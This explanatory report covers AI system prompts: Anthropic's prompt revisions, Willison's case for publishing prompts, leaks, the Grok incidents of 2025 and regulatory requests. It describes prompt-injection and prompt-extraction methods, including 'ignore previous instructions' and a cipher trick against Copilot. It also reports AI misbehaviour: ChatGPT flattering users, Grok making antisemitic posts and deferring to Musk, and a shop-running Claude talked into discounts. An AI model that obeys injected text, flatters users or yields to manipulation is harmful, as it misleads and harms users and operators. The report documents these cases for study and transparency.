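The evidence for the rules is a model's paraphrase in one conversation, which is weaker than a word-for-word copy obtained several times. Still, the tool's name appeared in the Fable 5 prompt, and Anthropic acknowledges that it publishes only the core text. If the paraphrase is accurate, the rules for Fable 5.1 require more patience than the single warning in the Fable 5 prompt. Anthropic may not have changed its policy, though, because Fable 5 may have had the same unpublished rules.

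### Explaining a change

A diff shows how the wording changed but rarely why. Willison often offers an explanation, and three of his explanations can be checked against other evidence.

The Opus 4.6 prompt bars Claude from using "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward". Willison wrote that Anthropic dropped the ban from the Opus 4.7 prompt "presumably because the new model no longer misbehaves in the same way". The ban was still absent from the Fable 5 prompt in June, but it returned in the Opus 5 prompt in July and reached the Fable 5.1 prompt in September. By then Anthropic had added the explanation that such words "come off as disingenuous".

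Willison could still have been right about Opus 4.7, because a later model can pick up a habit that an earlier one had lost. Breunig took that view in an expanded version of his essay, which tracked this and other instructions from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. He wrote that training often makes an instruction unnecessary, but sometimes "we get regressions". Alternatively, Opus 4.7 may never have lost the habit, and Anthropic may have restored the ban after complaints. Someone could test this by sending the same few hundred questions to Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 through the API, with no system prompt, and counting the words.

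The lyrics section appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of lyrics, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. But the leaked Claude 4 instructions had already banned lyrics in May 2025, so the policy can't have started with the lawsuit. At most, the lawsuit explains why Anthropic put a longer and stricter version in the core prompt. Even that is uncertain, because Anthropic revised the Opus 5 prompt on 30 October and 9 November without adding a lyrics section. If Anthropic was reacting to the lawsuit, it would have had reason to protect itself on every model, though the rule for Opus 5 may have been in an unpublished part of the prompt.

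The same Opus 5 revisions show that the date of a change can be misleading about its purpose. On 30 October, four days before the US midterm elections, Anthropic added a passage on politicians and voting, which tells Claude to treat every side with the same effort and tone. The timing could suggest that the company wrote it for the elections, but the fuller rules on helping people decide how to vote came on 9 November, after election day. Under those rules, Claude may name a candidate, but not a party, that matches a user's views.

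The third case is from April 2025, when ChatGPT was flattering its users. Willison compared its system prompt before and after OpenAI's emergency edit and blamed a line that told the model to match the user's "vibe". This was a natural guess, since OpenAI had just replaced that line with an instruction to avoid flattery. OpenAI later said that the line was not the cause, and Willison corrected his account. According to the company, the thumbs-up reward and other training changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The prompt edit was a stopgap, so Willison could not learn from it what had caused the flattery.

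## The case for publishing system prompts

Willison had to ask whether anyone had saved copies of ChatGPT's prompts from the flattery episode of April 2025 so that he could compare them, and the leaker Pliny had saved them. He ended his post by wishing that OpenAI would publish its prompts as Anthropic does, "so tricks like this weren't necessary".

Willison's arguments for publishing system prompts are passing remarks in posts written between 2022 and 2026. This report groups them into four claims. He says that companies can't keep their prompts secret anyway (2022 and 2023) and that prompts are the best documentation of a product (from 2024). He also says that developers should know everything that goes into the model they build on (August 2025), and that when a product misbehaves, outsiders need the prompt to check the company's explanation (July 2025).

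### Secrets that leak

Willison's earliest remark on the subject sounds like an argument for secrecy. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, published on 12 September, Willison (2022) wrote that a developer's prompt "becomes important IP" and imagined start-ups whose main asset was a well-written prompt. He also coined the term "prompt injection" in the post, for an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model has to process, and the model follows them. He asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate into Spanish a sentence containing instructions to ignore its previous instructions and print the full prompt. It printed the prompt, partly in Spanish. Within days, Twitter users had done the same to a recruitment company's bot and learned that it had been instructed to be positive about remote work.

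By 14 April 2023, Willison had stopped treating prompts as something to protect. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, called leaks "inevitable" and advised developers to treat their prompts as "effectively public data". That November he went further and told developers to publish their prompts. OpenAI had just started letting subscribers build GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. Willison (2023), in *Exploring GPTs*, shared the prompts for several of his own, including one that invents an animal chef for every recipe. He didn't want to use a GPT whose prompt he couldn't see, because a stranger might have given it odd instructions, and he didn't want to upload files without knowing what it would do with them. He asked OpenAI for a "view source" option, like the one that shows a page's code in a web browser.

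The comparison with web pages was not new. In December 2022 Willison (2022) had linked to a post by the writer swyx, who compared prompts to the JavaScript code that a website sends to every visitor's browser. Latent Space's *Reverse Prompt Engineering for Fun and (no) Profit* describes how swyx extracted the prompts behind Notion's new AI features within two hours, then published them to show that there was "nothing to fear". An answer from OpenAI's question-and-answer session on GPTs, quoted by a user in the forum thread *Magic words can reveal all of prompts of the GPTs*, also compared a GPT's instructions to code in the browser, but included a promise of "better protections for instructions and documents".

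OpenAI had a commercial reason to promise this. It had hinted that people who built GPTs might share in the revenue, and a builder has less to sell if anyone can copy the instructions. Willison replied that adequate protection was impossible, so OpenAI was giving builders the wrong impression. His reply doesn't address the concern of a builder whose whole product is a prompt and who would gain from even a few months of secrecy. Large companies have a much weaker case for secrecy, because copying Notion's prompts didn't give anyone its document editor and copying ChatGPT's prompt doesn't give anyone the model.

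Companies also treat extraction as a security problem. When OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, it said a new training method helped the model resist "jailbreaks, prompt injections, and system prompt extractions". Microsoft instructed its Copilot assistant to refuse to discuss its prompt, but a talk by Michael Bargury that Willison linked to in August 2024 included it. The prompt was extracted by asking Copilot to write it in a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet.

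Knowing a prompt can help an attacker. In December 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Grok's prompt began with the user's name, Twitter handle and location. Malicious text could therefore target one person, for example by telling Grok to give false information only to a user with a certain name. But Rehberger learned this without xAI's help, and a determined attacker could do the same. Removing those details would be a better defence than hiding the prompt.

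Willison argued in 2023 that openness could even help against attacks. If an assistant showed users the whole text it had assembled, including the web pages and emails it had read, they would have "a small chance" of spotting a malicious instruction. This would mean showing much more than the system prompt.

System prompts continue to leak, which suggests that a company gains little by relying on secrecy. The collection *System Prompts Leaks* includes prompts for GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2. But leaked copies can be incomplete or slightly wrong, so they don't give readers everything that publication would.

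### Prompts as documentation

In January 2025 Willison wrote that the prompt for Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, "doubles as better written documentation than any of the official sources". Readers could learn from it that Operator should ask for confirmation before completing a purchase but not before adding something to a cart, and that users have to solve CAPTCHAs themselves.

Willison found another example in June 2025, when Anthropic let the small apps that Claude builds send their own requests to Claude. He complained that the "crucial details" were in the tool descriptions. According to these descriptions, each request starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the app has to send the whole conversation every time, and Claude can't see errors in the finished app and should test its requests beforehand.

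This claim depends partly on the companies writing little other documentation. That October, Willison praised how Claude Code's prompt directs it to Anthropic's online documentation whenever a user asks how the program works, and he wished that ChatGPT and Claude's chat apps did the same. Good documentation could therefore provide much of the information he gets from prompts. But it is easier to neglect, because an outdated manual doesn't stop a product from working, as a badly outdated prompt might.

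A partly published prompt is less useful as a manual, and it can mislead readers who think it is complete. In April 2026 Willison called the tool descriptions missing from Anthropic's published prompts "arguably an even more important piece of documentation". He asked Claude for an exact copy and got descriptions of 23 tools, including ones for maps, recipes and sports results. Claude gives these descriptions to anyone who asks, so Anthropic probably did not leave them out to keep them secret.

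### The hidden GPT-5 prompt

A model used through the API can receive text that the developer did not send and may not know about. On 15 August 2025 Willison sent GPT-5 the words "current date" with no system prompt, and it answered correctly. It could not have known the date from its training, so OpenAI must have supplied it. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French, which showed that his prompt had not replaced OpenAI's.

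Tommy Hughes extracted what seems to be the hidden text. In it, OpenAI gives the date, tells the model that a developer's program may process its output, and sets "oververbosity", a measure of how long and detailed answers should be, to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Developers can override this setting with their own instructions about length. The text also includes an unexplained line, "Juice: 64".

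Willison could not confirm the text, but he suspected it was accurate because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked GPT-5 about its "oververbosity", the answer was about 3 out of 10, which matched the leaked text. He had supplied the word but not the number, so the match is some evidence that the leak is real.

Willison presumed the hidden text was part of the instruction hierarchy, under which OpenAI trains models to put the company's instructions above the developer's. As an API user, he wrote, "I want to know everything that is being fed into the model".

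Even the date in a system prompt may affect a model's answers. In December 2023 Willison quoted a test by Rob Lynch, who gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task under two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December. Across 477 answers for each prompt, the average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of about 5%. Lynch calculated that chance alone would almost never produce such a gap. The test was informal and covered one task on an old model, but a developer comparing a model's answers from different months would still want to know that the prompt had changed between them.

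The usual objections to publication are weak in this case. The text Hughes extracted is short and contains nothing of obvious value to a competitor or an attacker. xAI already publishes its equivalent. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found that xAI's public collection included the text it adds to requests from API users.

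### Grok in July 2025

In early July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok 3 began repeating antisemitic tropes on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". Neowin's *If you ask Grok 4 about Israel vs Palestine* reports that xAI had to remove the chatbot's ability to post there.

xAI was unusually open about its prompts at the time. It had started publishing them on GitHub after two unauthorised changes, the second of which, in May 2025, had led Grok to make racially charged statements. Igor Babuschkin of xAI had also written, in a post he or the company later deleted, that users "should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do".

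On 10 July Willison guessed that two lines in the prompt had caused Grok's racist posts. One told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased. The other told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Ian Bicking, a programmer, objected that it was "very credulous" to blame a change to the prompt, because a small edit could not make other companies' models racist. He argued that even if the edit had triggered the posts, xAI must have been laxer than those companies about safety in the model itself. Willison called this an astute point and added it to his post.

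Then xAI published its own account, blaming other instructions, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison checked the history of xAI's published prompts and found that this text had never appeared there. On 12 July he urged xAI to update the collection automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt, saying the manual process was "clearly not adequate for the job".

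If xAI's account is right, the incomplete set of prompts it had published led Willison to suspect the wrong lines. But he could also see from them that xAI was blaming instructions it had never published, which nobody could have noticed if the company had published no prompts at all.

Automatic publication would have shown which instructions xAI was using and when, but it could not have proved that they caused the posts. To prove that, someone would need to test Grok with and without the instructions. Repeating the test on other companies' models would also check Bicking's claim.

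Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking the newly released Grok 4 whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and demanding a one-word answer. It searched X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". For another user, it looked up Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Grok readily repeated its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk, though the obvious suspicion was that xAI had told it to follow his views. Willison guessed that Grok looked for Musk's opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner.

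On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation and added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Reading the prompt had helped because it made the obvious explanation unlikely. By xAI's own account the fault had not started in the prompt, but the company used the prompt to fix it, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT's flattery.

Willison never settled a third case. An anonymous user of Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, reported through the programmer Jeremy Howard that the model had refused to show its prompt. It had also answered "Yes" when asked whether the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it. Willison contrasted this with Babuschkin's promise of openness. He then learned that the refusal might have been a display fault, because xAI's prompts contain markup tags that the website may fail to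 show. Another user had got the model to produce the prompt for ordinary Grok 4 by asking for the tags in a different form, but the model might have found that text by searching the web. Willison concluded that it was impossible to tell. The model's "Yes" is weak evidence because the question was leading. xAI could have resolved the uncertainty by publishing the prompt for Grok 4 Heavy.

### How much a prompt controls

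Bicking's objection applies beyond Grok, since training shapes a model's behaviour in ways the prompt doesn't show. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* argues that prompts can show what developers intend, but that certifying a model as safe "requires evidence of its behavior". It recommends that companies also document how reliably each prompt produces the intended behaviour, and retest after every change.

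A 2025 experiment shows that a system prompt can be a poor guide to how a model behaves. Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a vending machine in Anthropic's office. In the system prompt, they told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Willison recounts that it sold metal cubes at a loss and that staff talked it into discounts and free goods.

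Prompts can also have large effects. OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode out of written instructions, and Willison marvelled at how much companies can achieve with them. Anthropic's tests of the safety instructions for Opus 5 support his view. Because the effects vary so much, readers need test results as well as the prompt. Companies therefore have good reason to publish both, and the variation does little to justify withholding the prompt.

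### What the companies publish

On 18 April 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was "the only major AI lab" to publish the system prompts of its chat products. Five months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found that xAI also published its prompts, and that OpenAI, Google, Meta and three Chinese companies did not. xAI's prompts were still public on GitHub in September 2026, but xAI had last updated them on 18 November 2025.

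Willison's statement was therefore wrong, since xAI is surely a major lab, but it was closer to the truth about current prompts. By April, xAI had gone five months without an update, and the leaked prompt for Grok 4.2 belongs to a later model than any the Future of Life Institute had listed in the collection. The automatic updates Willison asked for would have prevented this.

The companies also differ in what they publish for their coding agents:

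| Company | Prompts for chat products | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Core prompts, with past versions | Claude Code: closed source, prompts withheld |
| OpenAI | None | Codex: open source, including prompts |
| Google | None | Gemini CLI: open source, including prompts |
| xAI | Public, but last updated in November 2025 | Grok Build: open source |

Anthropic thus withholds what OpenAI and Google release, and releases what they withhold. In September 2026 Willison noted that Anthropic didn't publish the prompts for Cowork, its agent for office tasks, either. It publishes the prompts for its chat apps, but without the tool descriptions or the instructions for optional features.

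OpenAI and Google evidently don't regard every prompt as a trade secret or a security risk, but they may have reasons to treat chat prompts differently. Chat products have far more users, and a sentence about politics or self-harm is more likely to embarrass a company than one about code comments.

### What officials can ask for

US federal agencies may ask AI companies for system prompts, but they don't have to. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, carries out President Trump's order against ideological bias in federal AI and sets out what agencies must request when they buy language models. Every vendor must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, resources for users and a way to report biased answers.

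System prompts appear in a second list, of further information that an agency may request if it needs more assurance. The list covers prompts that tell a model how to respond when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. If the vendor is a reseller, the agency can also ask about any system prompt the reseller has added. The answers go to the agency, and the memo doesn't require anyone to publish them. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

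One of its principles could still encourage publication. It bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A company might argue that instructions in a published prompt are readily accessible, but OMB does not say whether they are.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give a "Model Report" on each model. Measure 7.1, as the Future of Life Institute quotes it, lists "providing the system prompt" among the report's contents. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) limits that chapter to providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most powerful ones. The code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that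 they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against them since 2 August 2026.

The report is for the EU's AI Office, and Measure 7.1 does not require companies to publish the prompt. The measure also refers to "the system prompt" as if each model had only one. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that a company can use one model with many prompts. It proposes that officials check whether a company has supplied the prompts for all its own products that use the model, and compare them with the prompts that outsiders have extracted. Large differences could mean that the company has submitted text it doesn't use.
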